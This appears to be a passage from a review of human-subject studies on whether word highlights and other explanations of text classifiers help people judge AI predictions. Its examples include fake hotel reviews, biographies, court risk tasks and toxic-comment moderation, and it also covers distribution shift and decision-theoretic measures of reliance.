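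Participants did not always learn the same pattern. In comments from people who scored nine, one person called repeated city names a sign of a fake review and another called them a sign of a genuine one. Another participant thought writers repeated "Chicago" to attract search engines, although crowd-workers imagining a stay had written the fake reviews.

### Editing reviews to see how the model responds

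Readers could test such theories if they could edit the text. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let 173 people do this with hotel reviews. Participants guessed the model's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit it to make the model less confident. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the hotel. The model's label and confidence updated as they typed.

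Each person worked on 20 training reviews, where most groups also saw highlights, and ten test reviews without highlights. A test review followed every two training reviews, so that people had little time to forget. These are the results for BERT:

| Help during training | Guessed BERT's label | Average fall in BERT's confidence on test reviews | Test reviews whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
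| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a linear copy of BERT | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

The researchers made the linear copy by training a simple classifier to reproduce BERT's predictions on another 13,700 reviews. The list showed this classifier's 20 strongest words for each label. On the test reviews, only the group with the list edited clearly better than the group without explanations. In a separate comparison using a linear classifier, people who had seen its weights lowered its confidence by about 3 points more than people who had not, though this result was borderline.

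No explanation significantly improved how well people guessed either model's labels. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few words that influence a model without understanding how all the words combine. The list's success also suggests that people learn more from a summary of the whole model than from highlights on one review at a time.

Participants only had to predict and change the model's output, so these results don't show that they became better at recognising fake reviews. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* also warns that people could use such patterns to write more convincing fakes.

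### Teaching people about the AI's mistakes

He and colleagues designed an exercise to teach the AI's weaknesses, which the earlier tutorials had left out. Halfway through the main task of 20 hotel reviews, participants read eight other reviews, corrected any highlights they thought were wrong, and decided whether the AI's label was right. They then saw the correct answer and the highlights they had failed to correct. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

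Among people who did the exercise, accuracy fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. They switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer 30% of the time, down from 38%, and kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice 61% of the time, down from 64%. People who saw the AI's mistakes at the start of the exercise became especially reluctant to accept correct advice, doing so 29% of the time, down from 43%.

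He and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression made people underrate the AI. However, the changes did not differ significantly between the control group and the groups that did the exercise, or between review orders. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could explain some of the decline.

The design of the exercise may also have misled people, because the AI was wrong on half of the eight reviews in the exercise but on only a fifth of the reviews in the main task. Even before the exercise, people thought the AI was right on about six out of ten reviews, when it was right on eight.

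The researchers also used the written guidelines to decide which highlights were correct, so a highlight could accurately reflect BERT's prediction and still count as an error. In one case, the feedback corrected "hotel" from deceptive to neutral, but *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* lists "hotel" among the words that consistently predict fake reviews in this dataset. Participants may have learned to distrust useful evidence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this particular lesson than against teaching people about an AI's mistakes in general.

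### What readers already know

What people know about a task before training also affects how they use highlights. On beer and book reviews, which people judge well unaided, highlights gave no benefit beyond that of a label with a confidence score. On fake hotel reviews, where unaided people perform near chance, highlights have sometimes helped. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in the AI's accuracy and in what the comparison groups saw.

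Even people who know the task may not be able to make sense of the model's evidence, such as the word "problems" in positive reviews. Qu and colleagues suggest that people judge sentiment by meaning and experience, while the model uses statistical patterns.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) presents two hypotheses: people who lack the intuition to judge whether a model is right should agree with it more often, and those who have that intuition should agree more when the explanation matches it. If both are true, highlights will help only when readers' intuitions separate the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

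Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI. Half read short biographies and chose among five professions, and the other half predicted people's incomes from tables. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same cases with the AI's label. For eight of these cases they also saw LIME scores, which appeared as red and blue highlights on the biographies. For the other eight they saw two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's predictions and the correct answers. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases.

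The participants drew on three kinds of intuition:

- They had a view about the answer itself. When it was strong, they often ignored the AI. When it was weak, they looked for a flaw in the explanation and usually accepted the label if they found none.
- They had views about which words or facts should matter, and these could lead them to reject an explanation or to change their minds.
- They had ideas about when an AI is likely to fail, such as when it had mislabelled a similar case.

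Highlights sometimes interfered with people's own judgement. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another saw that the AI had labelled a biography full of highlighted medical terms "professor", decided that the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the label. Knowledge of the subject made it easier to justify the AI's answer.

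| Biographies | Highlights | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (60.0% when working alone) | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Kept a correct first answer against a wrong label | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| Switched to a correct label after a wrong first answer | 72.2% | 58.3% |

With highlights, people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. In ten cases, someone with highlights gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In three of these cases the person found the highlights convincing, and in three more the person had only weak intuitions. In the other four, the person disagreed with the highlights but accepted the AI's answer anyway.

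Similar cases worked better partly because they could show that the AI was unreliable. People who started with the right answer kept it in seven of the eight cases where the AI had mislabelled both similar biographies. Chen and colleagues also think that separate examples let people read the biography first, whereas highlights appear on the text itself.

Only 13 people judged biographies, and most participants had experience with machine learning. No group saw the AI's label without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the highlights, rather than the label, persuaded people. On hotel reviews, by contrast, similar cases helped no more than a heatmap when people also saw the label. Readers can use ordinary knowledge of jobs to recognise relevant resemblances between biographies, but most don't know which resemblances between hotel reviews matter.

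### Tutors and other people

*AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants who were not tutors. Both groups completed a short lesson on effective praise, then judged whether a tutor's praise to a student was effective, for instance because it focused on effort instead of ability. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, supplied the labels and highlights, and its labels were right 80% of the time in the experiment.

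| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with the label and highlights | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, with the label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, with the label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was right, with the label | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong when the AI was right, with the label and highlights | 20.2% | 9.9% |

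Highlights barely changed the tutors' decisions. Non-tutors moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but across both groups the effect of highlights on either kind of error was not significant. Both groups took longer with highlights than with the label alone. Tutors spent 11.1 seconds on each response instead of 5.9, and non-tutors spent 12.6 seconds instead of 6.9.

Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the others, so their training had not given them a measurable advantage on this task. The researchers describe them as experts who trusted correct advice too little, but they may just have been more confident. Following the AI also doesn't explain all the errors on questions it got wrong, since both groups got slightly more than half of those questions wrong without seeing any advice. In the earlier quiz experiment, the experts did know more than the others,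 and they gained the most from highlights.

### Turning words into patterns people can read

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* uses language models to provide the explanations that Lai and colleagues' students had asked for. Neighbouring words can explain a puzzling word like "problems", but not "Chicago". The researchers gave four language models from 2024 and 2025 the 30 words that best predicted genuine or fake reviews and asked why those words might be predictive. They condensed the answers into nine patterns. One is that fake reviews often use general terms and prominent names, such as "hotel" and "Chicago". Another is that genuine reviews mention landmarks and specific places, which would explain "river" and "street".

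A plausible pattern can still be false, so the researchers tested whether the patterns helped the same language models classify the reviews. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4.5 percentage points, and the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, went from 66.9% to 69.6%. This suggests the patterns contain some real information, though the simple word-based classifier was still far more accurate.

Haiku's accuracy depended on where the patterns came from. With patterns it generated from its general knowledge of deception, its accuracy was 59.9%, lower than with no patterns. With patterns based on a sample of 60 reviews, its accuracy was 62.7%. A designer who asks a language model to explain fake reviews without giving it the classifier's words could therefore teach people something false.

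The patterns also seem to help people spot fake reviews without AI help. The paper reports an earlier experiment with 220 crowd-workers in which people who received patterns were significantly better at this than people who saw only the predictive words. This is better evidence of learning than a gain with coloured highlights on screen, because participants had no colours to count while deciding.

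In a smaller laboratory study, eight people judged hotel reviews, first with a predicted label and highlighted words, and then with a pattern attached to each word. All eight found the words alone confusing and reasoned about broader patterns once these were added. Seven accepted the patterns that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. The researchers took this as a sign of well-judged trust, but they did not report whether decisions improved. People who rely on their own ideas spot fake reviews only slightly better than by guessing, so a reader who keeps only the patterns that fit those ideas may discard the ones most worth learning.

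## What happens when the data differ from the training data

A pattern that held in the training data can mislead people when it doesn't hold in the text they are reading, even if they understand the pattern. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data people later use it on. Cases that resemble the training data are called "in-distribution", and cases from the changed data are called "out-of-distribution".

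Most experiments on highlights test people on data that resemble the training data. Researchers usually divide one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test people on another. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) argues that this is a best case for the AI, because the patterns it has learned also hold in the test, which leaves people little to add. When those patterns don't hold, the AI's accuracy can drop sharply, and people might notice that its reasons no longer make sense.

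### When "Chicago" is no longer a clue

"Chicago" has a weight of +0.9 in the invented hotel review because people who imagine a stay in Chicago tend to name the city. Suppose a real guest at a New York hotel writes that the bathroom was smaller than one in Chicago. The classifier adds 0.9 for "Chicago", subtracts 0.8 for "bathroom", and labels the review deceptive with a probability of 52%. Without "Chicago", the probability would be 31%. Someone who invents a stay in New York will probably write "New York", which may have little weight in a classifier trained on Chicago hotels.

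A highlight on "Chicago" would still be faithful, since the word did cause the wrong label. Readers who know why the word usually suggests a fake can see that the reason doesn't apply here. Readers who have only memorised "Chicago" as a sign of deception, or who count the highlights of each colour, will probably accept the wrong label.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (2023) uses the term "spurious features" for surface patterns in one dataset that don't determine the true label. In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Li, Ott and colleagues (2014) trained a linear classifier on Chicago hotel reviews and tested it on other kinds of reviews. It correctly classified 79.9% of New York hotel reviews, 78.5% of Chicago restaurant reviews and 55.0% of doctor reviews. Lai and Tan's similar classifier scored 87% on Chicago hotel reviews. Such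 a model can therefore apply much of what it learns to hotels in another city, but very little to doctors.

Highlights can also mislead when the fakes come from a different group of writers. Li and colleagues asked hotel employees to write fake reviews, and found that these contained the spatial detail that crowd-workers' fakes lack. A green highlight on "bathroom" could therefore make an employee's fake look genuine. Li and colleagues suggest that exaggerated feeling and overuse of words like "I" and "my" may be more reliable signs of a fake. Readers can't learn from the colours alone that "my" is still a useful clue and "bathroom" isn't.

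### Two court tasks and one text task

Liu and colleagues created distribution shifts by leaving certain cases out of the training data. They used three datasets:

- ICPSR has records of 40,551 defendants. The task was to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial. The AI learned from defendants aged 25 and over, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution.
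- COMPAS has records of 7,214 defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. Here defendants under 26 were out-of-distribution.
- BIOS has 205,360 online biographies, and the task was to choose among five professions, such as surgeon and physician. Biographies shorter than 281 characters were out-of-distribution.

Linear classifiers made the predictions. For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers, 216 for each of six combinations of training and help. Every worker judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. One group had no AI help, two had it only during a short training phase, and three also saw the AI's label and explanations while making decisions.

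The static explanations coloured the ten most important words in a biography, or all seven facts about a defendant. The interactive ones also let people delete words or change facts, such as a defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed.

| Task and cases | People alone | AI alone | Difference | People in the AI-assisted groups, compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR, in-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 | worse |
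| ICPSR, out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 | about the same |
| COMPAS, in-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 | worse |
| COMPAS, out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 | about the same |
| BIOS, in-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 | worse |
| BIOS, out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 | worse |

The last column summarises the paper's charts of how much better or worse each group did than the AI on the same cases. No group achieved complementary performance. Four of the six groups did slightly better than the AI on out-of-distribution ICPSR cases, but none of these differences was significant, and one of the four groups had received no AI help.

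The accuracy gap between people and the AI was smaller out of distribution in nearly every group. Among people without help, it shrank by 8.4 points on ICPSR, 3.9 on COMPAS and 12.4 on BIOS. On the two court tasks, ICPSR and COMPAS, it shrank because the AI's accuracy fell further than people's. On ICPSR, for instance, the AI lost 13.4 points and unaided people lost 5.0. On BIOS, the AI lost 7.5 points while unaided people gained 4.9.

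These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary shift. Liu and colleagues chose age and length limits that produced a large drop in the AI's accuracy, then drew five random samples and kept the one with the largest drop.

On out-of-distribution cases in the court tasks, the AI was hardly better than people, so persuading them to agree with it could not have raised their accuracy much. This makes the tasks a good test of whether explanations inform people. The type of explanation made no significant difference on these cases (p = 0.18 for ICPSR and 0.43 for COMPAS).

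On biographies, people who saw the AI's label and explanations while deciding generally did better than people who didn't, both in and out of distribution. But the AI was more accurate than unaided people on both kinds of biography, so agreeing with it more often would have helped. No group saw the label without explanations, so the experiment can't show what the highlights contributed.

The biographies also didn't test the problem with "Chicago". The word "surgery" suggests a surgeon in a short biography much as it does in a long one. Short biographies gave the AI fewer words, but its highlights probably meant much the same.

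### Whether people noticed the AI's mistakes

On ICPSR, people agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often when the data differed from its training data, and they also agreed less often with its wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised when the AI was likely to be wrong.

However, people who never saw the AI's predictions also matched its wrong answers less often. Since they had no advice to reject, their own judgements must have differed more from the AI's on young defendants, and the same difference could explain much of the result in the other groups. Three ICPSR groups matched the AI's right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones out of distribution, and two of those three could not see its predictions while deciding.

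On biographies, people agreed with the AI slightly more often out of distribution, although the AI was less accurate there. Liu and colleagues think people turned to the AI because they felt less sure of themselves with little text to read. On the short biographies, people who saw the AI's label and explanations also gave its wrong answers significantly more often than people who saw neither. The label alone may account for this, but the explanations did not prevent it.

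### Explanations that people can explore

Liu and colleagues hoped that people would find the AI's mistakes more easily if they could experiment with its predictions. But interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any task, or make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. Sessions with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the other sessions.

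Even so, on both court tasks, people who had interactive explanations while deciding were more likely to call the AI's help useful. There was no significant difference on biographies. In earlier interviews with 15 students, some had played with the controls at length and others had ignored them. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

Interactive explanations may also have reinforced people's biases. After the court tasks, participants named the three facts that had most influenced their decisions. On ICPSR, those who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three facts most closely correlated with the outcome. On COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex.

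One possible reason is that people test the factors they already suspect matter. Someone who changes a defendant's race and sees the prediction change learns that race affects the model, but may take this as confirmation that race should affect the decision. The evidence for bias is preliminary because it relies on people's accounts of their own reasoning. Race was also among the three strongest predictors in the COMPAS data, so some of the attention to it may have reflected a real pattern.

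### Rules for when to trust a model

Highlights might be more useful if people used them to decide where a model works, instead of judging its predictions one at a time. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tested this idea in content moderation. People wrote rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the model predicts it is toxic, report it". Many Reddit moderators already use simpler rules that report every comment containing a given word.

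Suppose 200 comments contain a certain word and 90 of them are toxic. The model predicts that 100 of the 200 are toxic, and 80 of those actually are. The simple rule reports all 200 comments, so its precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic, is 45%. The delegation rule reports only the 100 that the model predicts are toxic, so its precision is 80%, but it misses ten toxic comments.

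The researchers trained a rationale extractor built on BERT with 70,000 Wikipedia comments. They tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on 22,000 out-of-distribution comments from Reddit. A combined measure of its precision and coverage fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to 0.6 on Reddit. Even at a probability threshold of 93%, about 42% of the Reddit comments it flagged were harmless. When the researchers tried a version in a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to turn it off because of the false alarms.

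In the experiment, 240 Mechanical Turk workers searched for words, read comments that contained them, and submitted at least ten rules. Half worked with Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments. They earned more for reporting toxic comments and less for reporting harmless ones. Each worker had one of four displays:

- comments without any information from the model, for writing simple rules;
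- comments with predicted labels;
- comments with predicted labels and highlights on the words the model had used;
- the same labels and highlights, plus a list of the 15 words that the model used most often.

Delegation rules were more precise than the model alone on both sites (p < 0.001). They were also more precise than the simple rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. On Reddit, when the researchers measured the precision of each worker's rules together, workers who saw the list of words did worse than those who wrote simple rules (p = 0.004) or saw only predicted labels (p = 0.028).

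Explanations helped people find rules faster but did not help them find better rules. Only the display with the list made people significantly faster than predicted labels alone did (p = 0.031). Workers often took words straight from the list, including a common swear word that, on Wikipedia, was a good sign of an attack. On Reddit, people also used the word harmlessly, yet more than half of the workers who saw the model's predictions chose it as a rule. It was not among the ten most popular choices among workers who wrote simple rules.

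The list showed which words the model used often, and the researchers warn that frequent use doesn't make a word reliable. On Reddit, only six of the 15 words gave better precision than the model alone. Workers could have discovered this by reading the search results carefully, but the list may have encouraged them to skip that step.

In this kind of work, highlights help people set rules for when to trust the model. A highlighted swear word can prompt a moderator to search for the word, look at many predictions and decide whether to trust the model on similar comments, even if it doesn't show whether one comment is toxic. The resulting rule can improve thousands of decisions, or cause thousands of false alarms if it is wrong. The original newsgroup example, in which LIME showed that a classifier relied on "Posting", also concerned a whole model.

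*FIND* (2020) takes this further by letting people change the model. They view word clouds showing what activates each of a classifier's internal features, and switch off any feature that seems irrelevant or supports the wrong label. Newer systems also let people state a policy directly. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 social media users built filters by labelling examples, writing rules or instructing a language model. Instructing a language model generally produced better filters faster, although people found rules easiest when they had a specific topic in mind. The study did not test distribution shift.

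### What shift and highlights each contribute

Human help can become more valuable under distribution shift without highlights causing the improvement. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 84% to 77% under a shift. People who see only its label fall from 76% to 73%, and people who also see highlights fall from 78% to 75%. The gap between the AI and people with highlights narrows from 6 points to 2, but the gap without highlights also narrows by 4 points, from 8 to 4. Highlights add 2 points to people's accuracy both before and after the shift.

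Liu and colleagues' results support the claim about human help, though people caught up with the AI on two tasks and did not clearly outperform it on any. The results don't support the claim about highlights, because the gap also narrowed for people who had no help.

Later work suggests that even the claim about human help has limits. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, unaided people were right on 28.4% of the items where the AI had low confidence, about 9 percentage points below the AI. The data were not shifted, but the result shows that people can do even worse than an AI on cases that are hard for it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted formulas for combining human and AI judgements and tested them on topics left out of the fitting. The relationship between the two sets of judgements changed in ways that were hard to predict.

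People may also fail to adjust when the AI gets worse. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution data, where it was less accurate. *Warnings and Endorsements* found that people who saw a mix of typical and unusual cases did not vary their corrections to an AI's numerical predictions enough between the two. Warning them about unusual cases reduced their average distance from the best possible prediction by 35%. Also telling them when a case was typical brought the reduction to 49%. Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar aid that shows how closely each case resembles the training data. Highlights do not give people this information.

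No later experiment appears to isolate the effect of highlights when the text differs from the training data. He et al. gave distribution shift as a reason for teaching people about an AI's mistakes, but they trained and tested their model on the same collection of Chicago reviews. A direct test would be to train a classifier on Chicago hotel reviews, show people its labels with and without highlights, and compare how much the highlights help on Chicago reviews and on the existing reviews from other cities.

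## How much the highlights could have helped

When highlights fail to raise accuracy, an experiment doesn't show why. The highlights may have been poor, people may have used them badly, or people may have already used most of the useful information in the text. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty, can help separate these explanations. Researchers use it to compare people with an ideal reader, who knows how likely each text is to be genuine or fake and always picks the better answer.

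A framework published in 2025 and revised in 2026 applies this idea to explanations of AI predictions. It measures a highlight's value only by how much the highlight adds to the score on a particular decision. Highlights that change no decisions have no value by this measure, even if people like and understand them.

### An ideal reader as a yardstick

The framework needs a decision, a set of possible truths and a score. For hotel reviews, the score can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then compares four quantities, shown here with invented numbers:

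1. **The best score with the prior alone.** Someone who knows only that half of the reviews are fake can do no better than 50%.
2. **The best score with the text.** Suppose an ideal reader of the reviews would be right 90% of the time. The text is then worth 40 points, the most that anything drawn from it could add to the prior.
3. **The value not already in people's decisions.** Suppose moderators who see only the AI's label are right 70% of the time. An ideal reader who started from their answers and then read the text would reach 90%, so there are 20 points left to gain.
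4. **The measured effect.** If moderators who also see highlights are right 73% of the time, the highlights have added 3 of those 20 points.

In the framework's house-price example, an ideal agent who knows a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material predicts its price with an average error 24.2 percentage points smaller than an agent who knows only how prices vary in general. When both agents also have a person's estimate, the same three facts reduce the error by only 9 points, because the person has already used much of the information in them.

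An experiment on highlights is hardly worth running if people do almost as well as possible without them. On beer reviews, people who saw the model's predicted label and confidence were right 89% of the time, so highlights could have added at most 11 points. There was far more to gain on hotel reviews. Lai and Tan's linear classifier reached 87% from the words alone, so an ideal reader must be able to do about as well, and people who saw only the predicted label reached 61.9%, about 25 points lower.

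The ideal reader's score is hard to estimate because almost every text is unique. A reader who had memorised the test reviews and their answers would score 100%, but that score wouldn't measure how well they could judge new reviews. The framework therefore groups similar texts into clusters and tells the ideal reader only which cluster each text belongs to. If 15 of the 20 reviews in a cluster are fake, the ideal reader calls all 20 fake and is right about 75% of them.

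Large clusters discard useful differences between texts, and very small ones allow memorising again. The researchers use a program to try many numbers of clusters. It keeps the highest-scoring number for which two random halves of the data give scores within one percentage point of each other. The resulting ceiling depends on how good the clusters are. The researchers acknowledge that people could in principle beat it, because they read the actual review and can notice details that the clusters leave out. The measured effect of highlights avoids this problem because it comes directly from people's decisions.

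The ceiling also depends on how answers are scored. Counting correct answers treats missing a fake review as no worse than calling a real one fake, and few review sites would accept that the two mistakes are equally bad. When it is unclear how serious each mistake is, analysts can use the framework to repeat the calculation for every possible relative weighting of the two and report the lowest result.

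### Why highlights tell an ideal reader nothing

A program computes a highlight from the text and the model's prediction. An ideal reader who has both, and who knows how the program works, could produce the highlights without seeing them. Their appearance on the screen can't change the reader's estimate:

P(fake | text, label, highlights) = P(fake | text, label)

This follows from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing anything more about the truth, the new signal can't lead to better decisions than the original, whatever the payoffs. LIME's random deletions don't change this, because they are unrelated to whether the review is fake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, the 2024 paper that preceded this framework, makes the same point in a footnote.

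The argument implies that highlights can only help people who fail to use what the text already contains. Highlights could still help real readers, who don't know how likely each text is to be fake. The argument applies equally to the predicted label, which a classifier also computes from the text, yet Lai and Tan's participants did much better when they saw the label.

It also covers only explanations that add no new material. When a question-answering system reads out a sentence from Wikipedia, listeners get evidence they could not have worked out from the question. A fraud detector would also add evidence if it highlighted entries in an account history that the moderator could not otherwise see.

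The framework describes several ways in which a reader can fall short of the ideal:

- A misinformed reader gets a blurred version of the evidence, for instance by overlooking how often a review uses "my". Highlights may make the pattern easier to see.
- A misoptimising reader knows the patterns but applies them unreliably, perhaps from tiredness or lack of time. Such a reader can check whether the highlighted words fit what they know, and use the fit to judge whether the label is right.
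- An uninformed reader knows nothing about which texts are fake or how often the model is right, and so has no basis for judging either the label or the highlights.

By these descriptions, highlights could persuade readers as well as inform them. According to the 2025 version, misinformed readers might accept whatever conclusion an explanation implies, as long as it doesn't obviously contradict their beliefs. Whether that helps them depends on how often the model is right.

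### An objection to verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation must let people check the answer if it is to help them. The 2025 framework offers an objection to this requirement. It equates verifiability with directly containing information about the truth, such as the probability that the AI is correct. An uninformed reader could benefit only from an explanation with such information, but under the framework readers who know something about the task can benefit without it, provided their knowledge fits what the explanation tells them about the text.

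The objection is based on a misreading of Fok and Weld, who use "verifying" to mean determining whether an answer is correct. Their examples depend on this being quick. A path drawn through a maze gives an ideal solver no new information, since it follows from the maze, but it saves people the search. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of computing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In the framework's terms, a drawn path helps readers who have the evidence but can't process it without much effort, so the two accounts agree on this point.

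The objection is stronger against the claim that a person and an AI together can outperform each working alone only if the explanation lets the person check the AI's answer, because partial evidence can be enough. A reader who rejects labels with odd-looking highlights can outperform the AI without verifying any answers, as long as most of the odd highlights accompany wrong labels. Fok and Weld themselves accept that an explanation can expose a glaring fault in the AI's reasoning, and they describe verification as a matter of degree.

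So verifiability isn't logically necessary, but this doesn't make highlights any more useful in practice. Judging whether "my" is a sensible reason takes more than a little knowledge of fake reviews, and people who know a lot about them need the highlight less.

### What real and random heatmaps added

The same researchers applied their framework to Lai and Tan's hotel reviews and to Bansal and colleagues' sentiment experiments. These are the measured effects on accuracy, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points:

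| Task and display | Effect on accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews, random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, various highlights | between −0.02 and 0.01 | |

The first figure is close to the 10.6-point difference in the original results. The re-analysis calls this heatmap LIME-based, but Lai and Tan took the shades from the weights of their linear classifier. The appendix to the re-analysis also describes picking the ten words with the largest weights, so the label appears to be a mistake. The label doesn't change the measured effects, which depend only on what participants saw and decided.

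The random heatmap produced about 7 of the 10 points, even though its words were chosen arbitrarily and so could not have pointed to the patterns the classifier had found. The choice of words can therefore account for at most the remaining 3 points, which is a serious problem for the claim that the highlights informed people.

Even those 3 points are uncertain. With 1,600 judgements for each display, the difference between two displays has a standard error of about 1.6 points, assuming the judgements are independent. A 3-point gap is therefore of borderline statistical significance. The published intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show whether the displays differ, because both effects are measured against the same label-only group.

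Greater agreement with the model could also explain the gap. People agreed with the model 5.3 points more often with the real heatmap than with the random one. If that extra agreement were spread at random over the reviews, it would add about 3.9 points of accuracy, which is more than the real heatmap gained over the random one.

The rates at which people followed right and wrong labels also give no sign that the real heatmap made people better at choosing when to follow the model. If accuracy with the random heatmap was about 69%, people followed the label roughly 74% of the time when it was right and 67% when it was wrong. With the real heatmap, the figures were 79% and 74%, so it made people follow the model more whether its label was right or wrong.

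Random colours may have helped people by slowing them down and making them read more carefully. The accuracy figures don't rule this out. But the benefit would come from the colouring itself, so a designer could get it without computing which words influenced the model.

The framework's ceiling can't settle the dispute either. It measures what an ideal reader gains from the text, and the text is the same whichever words are coloured, so real and random highlights have the same ceiling. A high ceiling shows that better help is possible, but it doesn't show whether a particular set of highlights provides it.

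On the sentiment tasks, where the AI was no more accurate than its users, the small effects agree with Bansal and colleagues' own conclusion.

### Following too little or following the wrong advice

People can lose accuracy by following an AI too often or too rarely overall, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* calls reliance loss, or by following it on the wrong cases, which it calls discrimination loss. The paper considers only cases where a person's independent answer differs from the AI's.

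In an invented example, a moderator and an AI each judge 20 reviews. They agree on ten and are right about eight of those. On the other ten, the AI is right seven times and the moderator three times. The AI alone would get 15 right, and someone who always knew which of the two to follow would get 18.

The moderator follows the AI on five of the ten disagreements. It is right on four of these, and the moderator is right on two of the other five, for a total of 14. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI exactly five times would choose five of the seven cases where it was right and keep all three of the moderator's correct answers, for a total of 16. The moderator's shortfall of four reviews therefore divides evenly:

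- Two reviews are reliance loss (18 − 16), from following the AI five times when seven would have been best.
- Two reviews are discrimination loss (16 − 14), from following it on the wrong five.

The usual definition of overreliance mixes how often people follow the AI with whether they follow it on the right cases. This moderator accepted one wrong label, which counts as overreliance, even though they should have followed the AI more often. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but to follow it on the right cases, they need information that varies from case to case.

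In the paper's hotel review experiment, people did worse with every display that included a label than they would have done by always following the AI. Even if they had always picked the better of the AI's answer and their own, they would have done only slightly better than the AI alone. People therefore had almost no chance to outperform the AI, however good the highlights were.

Reliance loss was similar whether people saw a heatmap that coloured ten words in each review or a statement that the model was 87% accurate, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. The paper suggests that the statement helped people tell when the AI was the better judge. Because the statement was the same for every review, it could only have done this indirectly, for example if people came to overrule the model only when they felt sure of themselves.

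LIME only shows how the AI reaches its answers. The paper recommends explanations that show how those answers relate to the truth. For example, a display might show how often the model has been right on similar reviews.

The division into two losses rests on strong assumptions. It requires an independent answer from each person, but Lai and Tan's participants saw the advice from the start, so the independent answers have to come from other people. The ideal score is also an estimate. The main analysis sets it too high by treating the truth about each review in the data as known, and a second analysis sets it too low by grouping the reviews into clusters. Both analyses led to the same conclusions.

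### Combining judgements instead of showing advice

If people are poor at deciding when to accept advice, one solution is to remove that decision. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that does this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only for disagreements.

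The researchers did not run the procedure live. They simulated it on ten existing datasets, using the AI's answers and every possible pair of people who had worked without help. On average, the tree was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than people who received AI advice without an explanation. Four of the datasets also included explanations. These are the main results for text:

| Display compared with the tree | Tree's advantage in points | 95% interval |
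|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, label alone | +6.6 | 3.0 to 10.3 |
| Hotel reviews, label and heatmap | −4.0 | −7.3 to −0.8 |
| Hotel reviews, label and stated accuracy | −6.0 | −9.3 to −2.5 |
| Beer reviews, label and confidence | +0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 |
| Book reviews, label and confidence | +2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |

On hotel reviews, the tree's human members lowered its accuracy. If both people guess, they agree half the time, and their shared answer is right 50% of the time regardless of the AI's vote. When they disagree, the AI's vote decides and is right 87% of the time. The average is 68.5%, about what the tree achieved. People with a label and a heatmap reached 72.5% because they let the AI decide more often. The tree also did no better than a label with a random heatmap.

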